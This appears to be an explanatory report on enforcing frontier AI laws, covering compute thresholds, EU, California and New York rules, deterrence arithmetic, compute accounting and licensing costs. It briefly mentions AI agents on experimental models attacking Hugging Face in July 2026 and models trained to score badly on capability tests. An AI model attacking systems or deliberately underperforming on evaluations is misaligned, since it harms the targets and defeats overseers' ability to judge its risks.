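# Enforcing Frontier AI Rules: Costs, Evasion and Realistic Compliance

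## The rules, and what it means to enforce them

Frontier AI rules are laws and proposed laws that apply to the most capable AI models and the organisations that train them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained the first working example of a rule triggered by the amount of computing used in training, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. Since 2023, the European Union, California and New York have passed their own statutes, members of Congress have proposed much harsher ones, and campaigners have drafted treaties that would stop the largest training runs worldwide.

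Most developers that these rules cover are large, well-known companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and many would do much of what the statutes require anyway. It is harder to work out how to enforce such rules against a developer or government that does not want to comply.

### Developers, compute, chips and weights

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains AI models as capable, or nearly as capable, as the best available. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, step by step until the model gives useful outputs. The finished weights can be copied like any other computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight models.

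Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a chip. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these steps per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. The totals are so large that laws give them as powers of ten. 10^26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, ten times as much as 10^25.

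Since chips differ in speed, analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that can do roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training. If a training run gets 40% of that in practice (a rough but ordinary figure), 10,000 H100s need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 290 days to reach 10^26. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of a 10,000-chip facility at about 10 megawatts and says a facility of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container. At the same 40%, that container would take most of a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest limit on total training compute in any of the treaty proposals the paper surveys. The proposal with that limit also sets a tighter one, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of an existing model.

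So the choice of exponent determines whom the authorities have to watch. Far more people could pay for a container than for a 10^25 FLOP run, whose cost the European Commission put at tens of millions of euros in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A online in March 2025. The Commission expected only a handful of companies to reach that scale.

### Licences, thresholds and controls on weights

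Under licensing, nobody may carry out an activity until an authority permits it. An enforcer has to show only that the developer had no licence, not that the model was dangerous. None of the European or American statutes in this section requires a developer to get permission to train a model. The closest is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the state's RAISE Act. From January 2027, it bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless the developer has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. This is a registration requirement, with no safety test that an applicant could fail. Two of the treaty drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require an actual licence for training above 10^25 FLOP.

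A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty, licence or ban applies. It determines who owes a duty, but not what the duty is. Legislators like thresholds because a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, an outsider can in principle check it afterwards, and universities and small firms fall well below the limit. Thresholds differ in legal force. *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act creates a presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", but the provider may contest the classification, and the Commission may designate other models whatever their compute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) instead defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement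 learning. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as better methods achieve the same capability with less compute.

Model-weight controls restrict who may hold, copy or receive a trained model. A government can require the developer to guard the weights, forbid their export without a licence, or forbid their publication. California has taken only the mildest of these approaches. Large developers there must describe how they secure unreleased weights, but they must report a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the state may never learn of a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. The federal government went further for a few months. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed export controls on some weights as well as chips, but BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, abandoned the rule before companies had to comply.

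### What is in force, what has lapsed and what is only proposed

The European rules are the strictest now in force. Providers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. *Article 101*, in the same edition, caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission also listed the power to have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

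California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both legislatures lowered the penalties from earlier versions. An earlier version of New York's act allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation, and the amended one cut both limits by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's maximum was also $10 million before late amendments lowered it, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

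The United States has no binding federal statute of this kind, only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

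Two proposals in Congress would change this. The milder is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* puts its trigger at 10^26 operations, and Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a site for writing to Congress, puts the fine at at least $1 million a day. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want an outright ban. On 3 September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, still called their bill "forthcoming legislation". Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the forbidden systems by what they can do and gives no FLOP figure.

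Almost all the other rules here depend on training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European, American and British regimes and found no duty triggered by the computing a model uses once it is running.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or Commission designation | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
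| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force | California Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
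| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Report large training runs and safety tests to the government | None in the order itself | Revoked January 2025 | Ansari |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Export of advanced chips, or of closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations | Get a BIS licence first | Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison per violation, under the general export-control statute | Issued January 2025; BIS dropped it in May 2025 | BIS; Export Control Reform Act |
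| White House accord | A company's own agreement | Internal safety team and outside auditor | None | Voluntary; dated 29 September 2026 | Reuters |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability: human level or above across a broad range of tasks, or able to disempower humanity | Do not build or deploy; pause advanced development until a new agency has rules | "Corporate death penalty"; 20 years in prison for individuals | Proposed; not law | Sanders and Casar |
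| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Above 10^26 operations | Submit models to a federal evaluation programme | At least $1 million a day (a minimum) | Proposed September 2025; not law | Legisletter |
| Treaty proposals | Total training compute above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, depending on the draft | States prevent larger runs; most drafts also license or monitor smaller ones | No common figure | Drafts by researchers and campaigners | Koopmanschap and Barten |

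The gap between the maximum European and American fines grows with a company's revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which the state's heavier duties begin. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, California's maximum is the same, but the European maximum is €300 million.

The American statutes also have gaps. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has less than $500 million in revenue must publish a transparency report and report critical incidents. But the main penalty clause in both California and New York applies only to large developers. New York's definition of a "person" also covers only companies, partnerships and other nongovernmental bodies, so it excludes government laboratories.

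### From a rule to a penalty

Enforcing any of these rules takes a series of steps, and the authorities have to manage all of them.

Regulators have to know who is covered. At present they mostly rely on developers to identify themselves, by notifying the European Commission or filing a statement in New York. A developer that doesn't disclose a training run stays off the list unless someone else discovers the run. California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem, because they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to aim for ones that people other than the developer can verify.

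Regulators then have to observe what the covered developers do, and small differences in drafting affect how much they can see. A large developer in California must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. In New York, the regulator has to agree to the schedule. The European Commission can go much further and demand documents or access to the model itself.

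After noticing a violation, a regulator still has to prove it. To fine a provider, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its answer. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Refusing access or supplying misleading information is an offence in its own right, so a provider cannot escape a fine merely by hiding the evidence. California's attorney general has to win a civil action, and can sue a developer for, among other things, failing to follow its own published framework. How easy that is to prove depends a good deal on how the developer wrote the framework. A promise to "consider appropriate testing", for example, is hardly possible to break, unlike a promise to test every model for a named capability before release.

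The authorities must then impose a penalty, and they must be able to repeat the whole process against the same developer and against others who are watching. New York triples its maximum penalty for later violations. S. 2938 would charge a penalty for each day of a violation, which matters when the violation keeps earning the developer money.

Strength at one step of enforcement cannot make up for weakness at another, because the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose the authorities know of 90% of covered developers, notice half of the violations those developers commit, and prove two-thirds of the cases they notice. A violator then has a 30% chance of being penalised, although each rate sounds tolerable on its own.

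### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning in 1968. Somebody who weighs up a violation compares what they would gain with what they should expect to lose, and the expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In the simplest version, where every violation that comes to light is also punished, the condition for deterrence is:

detection rate × penalty > gain from violating

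The detection rate is the share of violations that the authorities or the press discover. If a violation is worth $10 million to the developer and has a one-in-five chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed $50 million to deter it, because a $50 million penalty gives an expected loss of exactly $10 million. If only half of the discovered cases end in payment, the penalty must exceed $100 million.

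If one violation in five is discovered, California's maximum penalty of $1 million deters only violations worth less than $200,000 to the company. New York's $3 million penalty for repeat violations deters those worth up to $600,000, and the €300 million ceiling for a company with €10 billion in turnover deters those worth up to €60 million.

The state laws can still be useful, because the gain from breaking them is often small too. A developer that fails to publish a document saves some staff time and perhaps some embarrassment, and a $200,000 fine may well outweigh that. The attorney general can also count several violations in one case, and a developer found to have misled the public about catastrophic risk would lose customers and staff as well as paying the fine. Having to withdraw a model from the European market could cost far more than a fine of 3% of turnover. All of these losses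 belong on the penalty side of the condition.

But fines of that size would be far too small to enforce a ban. If a forbidden training run promised a lead over every competitor, the gain might be in the billions, and a fine in the low millions would just be another project cost. The penalties Sanders and Casar propose, closing the company and imprisoning the people responsible, fit that kind of gain better. Even these have limits, because a company cannot lose more than everything it has, and a government that runs its own project may be beyond the reach of any court. Where punishment is not enough, the authorities have to make the violation impossible, which is the main argument for controlling chips and weights as well as punishing developers.

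The condition also assumes that violators calculate whether to comply, and many do not. Careless violators miss a deadline, miscount their compute or misread a definition, and would have complied if someone had pointed out the mistake. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool, which suits these cases, and keeps its formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. California similarly excuses a false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

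A determined violator has decided that breaking the rule is worth it and tries to hide the violation. Dialogue gives such a developer more time, and self-reporting lets it choose what the authorities see. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use, and found that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial production. But they are ready only where a company cooperates in running them and users have low to medium ability. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A high compliance rate among known companies is therefore weak evidence that a rule would hold against someone trying to break it.

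### Who pays

Enforcement cost is what the authorities spend to find, prove and punish violations. Compliance cost is what the regulated parties spend to obey, including the cost of delay. People often combine the two as "the cost of regulation", but one can rise as the other falls. A total halt to large training runs would be expensive to obey, since developers would lose the models they planned to sell, but comparatively simple to check at a known data centre, where inspectors could confirm that the chips were off. A rule that allowed some kinds of training and forbade others would cost developers less but be harder to check, because inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing.

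New York has moved part of the cost of enforcement onto the industry by dividing the regulator's operating expenses among the large developers. That works while the developers are few and rich. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as the threshold falls, because more actors will be able to break the rule, and many of the new ones would be poor candidates for a levy.

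Lowering the cost of compliance also makes evasion easier to deter, because the money a developer saves by not complying is part of its gain from violating. If a rule costs $10 million to obey and one in five violations is detected, the penalty must exceed $50 million to deter evasion. If the authorities find a way to get the same protection for $2 million, the penalty only needs to exceed $10 million, without any extra inspectors.

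## Deciding which developers and models are covered

The choice of trigger, like the choice of exponent, determines how many parties the authorities have to watch. If a rule covers ten companies, a regulator can assign staff to each of them. If it covers several hundred models, including some from organisations the regulator has never heard of, the same staff can only check a sample, and the detection rate falls. Ideally, a developer could tell before training whether the rule applied, an outsider could check this afterwards, the trigger would be hard to game, and the rule would catch few harmless projects. Legislators mostly choose among training compute, the size or spending of the company, and the capabilities a model shows in tests.

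### Compute, company or capability

Developers know their training compute in advance and can't easily use less without ending up with a weaker model, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out. Checking the figure afterwards is easiest when the developer rents its chips, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and an auditor could convert their invoices into FLOP. A developer with its own data centres has no such invoices. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that developers report their compute accurately or report every run. For now, a regulator verifying a figure has to start from the developer's own records.

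Compute is also a rough guide to danger. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But a regulator would struggle to verify how much of the data was biological, and some hazardous specialised models may need so little compute that no practical threshold would cover them.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model. Its sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American banks and insurers already work under rules of this kind, partly because their products change quickly. AI models change quickly too, and a law that attaches duties to each model has to define when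 a fine-tuned or recombined version counts as a new one. A company-level law can require the company to report major new capabilities at regular intervals, whichever model they appear in. It can also cover hazards that aren't specific to any model, such as a badly guarded algorithmic secret or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat linked companies as one, as the common-control tests in banking do, and that a split would be easy to notice among so few firms. This is convincing for American companies with audited accounts, but less so for a developer funded from abroad or by a government. A spending test would also cover developers that a revenue test could miss. The heavier duties in California and New York depend on revenue, and a developer funded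 by investors may have little revenue, however much it spends on training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have a weaker reply to the objection that their rule would miss dangerous models from smaller developers. They argue that frontier companies would still need rules of their own if hazardous capabilities spread, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Their trigger therefore works better for supervising the largest firms than for enforcing a ban, which has to bind small developers too.

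Tested capability fits the risk most closely, but developers can only measure it reliably after training, so it is a poor trigger for a licence they must obtain beforehand. The results also depend on the tester. A small change in wording can change a model's score, and test questions may have leaked into the training data. Failing to find a dangerous capability doesn't prove that the model lacks it, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the relevant tests. A capability trigger also gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, and the public currently depends on those companies for much of what it knows about the risks. Capability works better as a second way to bring a model under a rule, as with the European Commission's power to designate models.

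The number covered depends on whether a rule counts models or companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and chips, listed 33 public models that developers had probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. The 33 models came from only 12 developers.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Checkable afterwards? | Main ways to game it | Parties caught |
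|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the planned model, data and chips | Partly, from chip and billing records | Leaving work out of the count; using more computation after training | 33 public models from 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 |
| Company spending | Yes, from budgets | Yes, where auditors have access to the accounts | Splitting the company; relabelling costs | Five to ten firms in the United States |
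| Tested capability | No | Only with access to the model, and testers may disagree | Not testing; training the model to do badly on tests | Unknown until someone tests |

### How to count training compute

A developer can calculate training compute from the design of the model. If N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then:

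training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Running one token through a model during training takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, the total is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

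Even this simple formula can be misapplied, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should then include only those. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give six times the threshold.

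An inspector can also start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, this gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth more than the first method. An inspector who knew only that utilisation was between 30% and 50% would get a range of 3.3 to 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is accurate enough to classify a model well above a threshold, but may not settle whether a model close to it is covered.

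Without access to records, outsiders can only infer compute from how well a model performs. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and by as much as a factor of about five. It did not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such an estimate could justify a request for records, but it would be weak grounds for a fine.

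The larger disagreements are about which work to count. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The EU's AI Act also counts other activities meant to improve the model before release, and names synthetic data generation (using a model to write training data) and fine-tuning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended leaving out repeated computations and discarded branches of training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that this recommendation would let developers omit much of their work, and that the count should cover everything the developer spends on a project, except freely available resources made by others and work that only reduces risks to society.

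An imaginary project shows how much depends on this choice:

| Activity | Compute, in units of 10^25 FLOP | Final run only | Casper and colleagues' principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 6.0 | Counted | Counted |
| Work repeated after crashes | 0.5 | Left out | Counted |
| Branches tried and discarded | 2.0 | Left out | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 | Left out | Counted |
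| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 | Left out | Counted |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | 0.4 | Left out | Exempt |
| Total counted | | 6.0 | 11.0 |

This project falls 40% below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the narrow count and 10% above it by the full count. The difference may grow, because companies now use a larger share of their compute on the later stages of training. These stages once used about 1% of the total, but by 2025 industry observers put their share at 10% to 20%, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan.

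DeepSeek-V3 is an example of narrow accounting. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs V3 had partly learned from. Casper and colleagues would count such teacher models unless someone else had made them freely and openly available. They would also limit that exemption so that a developer could not publish a half-finished model and then continue training it without counting the earlier compute. Anything the same developer had released in the previous six months or so could still count.

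Casper and colleagues want each developer to submit an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. This would also make cheating easier to punish, because a regulator can disprove a specific false entry. They also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the rule. With only one threshold, a developer could stay under it by switching between machine-written data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute, and human-written data, which is expensive but takes none.

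Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two questions that would remain: what should happen when a model keeps learning after release, and what should happen when a covered model discovers a design that lets its developer train an equally capable successor below the threshold. Regulators could settle both by decree, but states might settle them differently, which could leave a model covered in one state but not in another.

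### How a fixed threshold ages

The faster new methods and better data reduce the compute needed for a given capability, the sooner a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Suppose legislators set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because models with some dangerous capability need that much, and the requirement then falls threefold a year. After about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3), it will have fallen tenfold, and a developer will be able to build a model with that capability using 10^25 FLOP without being covered by the law.

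A common assumption is that the compute needed to reach a given AI result falls threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this rate to estimate that a result that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and reached a central estimate of about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to frontier training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might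 Actually be 60× per Year* considers only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | Low end of Epoch AI's range |
| 3× | 2.1 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| 6× | 15 months | Ho and colleagues |
| 10× | 12 months | Epoch AI's best guess |
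| 60× | 7 months | MIRI |

These estimates are uncertain because researchers often don't know how much compute a model took, and some of the trend lines are based on only a few models. Still, MIRI measures something close to what an enforcer needs to know, which is the least compute anyone would need to reach a capability level already considered dangerous. An evader only has to reach that level, not match the average developer of the day.

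The gains may also be smaller for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes account for most of the progress from 2017 to 2023, and that both help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from an older design to the transformer, which today's language models use. In the paper's experiments, that switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If the pattern holds, a developer hiding a modest training run would benefit less from new methods than the published rates suggest. But the largest of these experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of California's threshold, so the pattern may not hold for much larger runs. Small developers can also train on data written by stronger models, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the measured progress.

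A fixed compute threshold misses some dangerous models and, over time, covers more and more ordinary ones. The compute used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The first model known to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030.

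A spending trigger also becomes outdated. If chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, the cost of training a model to that capability falls about 4.5-fold a year. A capability that cost $1 billion in compute would cost about $50 million two years later.

Regulators can update a threshold, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it, and both sides can cite the same technical progress. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed the European Commission to raise the 10^25 FLOP threshold and relieve local firms. Barnett (2026) argues on safety grounds in *The Closing Window* that a threshold must be lowered once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it.

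The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Casper and colleagues recommend revisiting thresholds every three to six months. At a sixfold annual decline, the compute needed for a given capability falls by almost 60% in six months, so less frequent reviews would leave large gaps in coverage.

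Some researchers would avoid repeated updates by defining the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might set the limit at the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP using 2023 methods. But there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment. After two years, Epoch AI's range of twofold to fiftyfold improvement a year would put the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP anywhere from 2.5 × 10^24 down to 4 × 10^21 FLOP, and a developer could reasonably dispute in court which figure applied.

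### Computation after training

A training threshold counts the computation used to train a model. But developers and users can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computation for each task, so that it can reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Running a finished model is called inference, and the computation it uses does not count toward the training threshold.

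OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this approach prominent. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, and the later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Epoch AI thinks both small models were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If so, neither the European nor the California threshold would have covered them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong.

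In an illustration from Ansari, a model that answers in a single pass might need 10^26 FLOP of training to reach a capability that another model could reach with only 10^24 by making repeated attempts and reasoning for longer. The second model uses more compute for each answer, which makes it unattractive for a company with millions of users, but much less so for someone who needs a few very good answers, such as the plan for a cyberattack.

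Adding inference to the threshold would be difficult. The total computation a model uses after release mostly reflects how popular it is. A harmless model with hundreds of millions of users could exceed the limit, while a dangerous one run privately by a small group might stay below it. Computation per answer is more informative, but it varies between questions, users often choose it, and developers rarely publish it.

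Barnett suggests that a model that only becomes dangerous with a great deal of inference may need a large cluster of chips that the authorities already monitor. But he also notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. A group with a small cluster could run it for longer, and the main drawback would be the delay. A spending trigger avoids part of the problem because it covers a large developer however it divides computation between training and use, but it doesn't cover a customer or someone who has downloaded the weights.

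### The price of a lower threshold

Lawmakers can lower the training threshold to compensate for better methods and greater use of compute at inference. The strictest of the treaty drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would license or monitor training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more and any cluster larger than 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. A rule at that level would cover many university laboratories and small companies, as well as sites that are far harder to find than a frontier data centre.

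Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, and only 156 of them were prominent enough for its list of notable models. A regulator able to examine 30 models a year could cover all the notable models that Epoch AI projected for the start of 2027 if the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, but fewer than one in ten of the models already known in 2025 if it were 10^23. If the chance of detection falls in proportion, the penalty has to be about 11 times as large to deter the same violation.

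Tiers would reduce this problem. A law could require a short registration from everyone above a low threshold and reserve inspections for the largest runs, as several of the treaty drafts do. But the developers who most need inspecting would be the least likely to register. Tiers would also eventually stop working as training methods improve. If training efficiency rises threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^23 in a little over six years. At tenfold a year, that would happen in three years. Barnett therefore thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need limits on AI research as well. Without them, he expects thresholds to become unworkable at some point, for example if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

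## Licensing and supervising developers at home

Frontier developers are easiest to regulate when their offices, staff and bank accounts are inside the enforcer's jurisdiction. The authorities know where to find them, courts can order them to hand over documents, and they have too much to lose to disappear. There are also few of them, so a regulator could get to know each one well. Even so, California spent much of the second half of 2026 trying to get OpenAI to explain what had happened in the company's tests.

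### What a licensing authority does

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to make developers follow safety standards. A supervisory authority can punish violations through fines, public announcements or exclusion from the market. A licensing authority decides beforehand whether a developer may proceed, as governments do with aircraft, power stations, medicines and banks. The paper recommends licences only for the riskiest AI work, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and lighter rules look inadequate.

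A licence could cover the release of a model, its development, or both. Release licences are more familiar from other industries. A drug company, for example, may test a medicine for years but needs approval to sell it. But thieves can steal a model before release, staff use it internally, and some models are never released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 ran on experimental OpenAI models still in testing, so a release licence would not have covered them. Development licences are rarer, but Anderljung and colleagues found American precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

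A developer applying for a licence would state its planned compute, where the chips are, how it will guard the model's weights and which dangers it will test for. Officials would then test the model themselves or audit the developer's tests. Auditing is cheaper, but to find out what a thief could do with the model, examiners need the version without its public safeguards and enough computing power to test it thoroughly. A development licence is considered before there is a model to test, so officials would have to judge the developer's plans, security and record.

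The authority would probably approve most applications with conditions. It might limit a model to vetted users, require the developer to monitor it in a particular way, or forbid the release of its weights. Someone then has to check that the developer complies. Anderljung and colleagues list powers to demand information, visit sites and require audits. Inspectors could, for example, compare the log of training runs with cloud or electricity bills and talk to engineers without their managers present.

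After an incident, investigators have to secure the logs before anyone overwrites them, find out whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and decide whether the licence should change. They also need the power to suspend the licence. A suspension can take effect within hours for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but it does not stop people from using copies of a model they have already downloaded. Because a suspension also hurts every customer who relies on the model, an authority with no milder option may hesitate to use it. Stopping new training runs while leaving existing services online would often be easier to defend.

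### What comparable agencies need

The staffing of two existing agencies gives a rough idea of the cost, though neither agency issues licences. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many of them worked on research and industrial policy. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but cannot order a developer to change them, had more than 100 technical staff in the same year.

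The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills applicants for its reviewers' time. Its rate in fiscal year 2025 was $318 an hour, including overhead, so 10,000 hours of review cost about $3.2 million. The applicant's own costs can be far higher. The Commission spent about three and a half years reviewing a small reactor designed by NuScale, which said it had put more than $500 million and two million hours of labour into the application. Drug review is faster and more standardised. The US Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025 for an application with clinical data, and it aims to decide on most standard applications for new kinds of drug within ten months of accepting them.

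The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles far more applications and spends much less time on each. In 2025 it processed about 30,500 licence applications, taking an average of 62 days against a statutory benchmark of 90, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. At that pace, about 5,200 applications are pending on an average day (30,500 × 62 ÷ 365). Its exporter services office answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025.

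In April 2026 that system was struggling with AI chips. Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) blamed licensing bottlenecks, staff departures and a lack of policy direction. BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its staff, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*. That implies about 430 remained. Even if all of them had worked only on licences, each application could have received only about three days of one employee's time.

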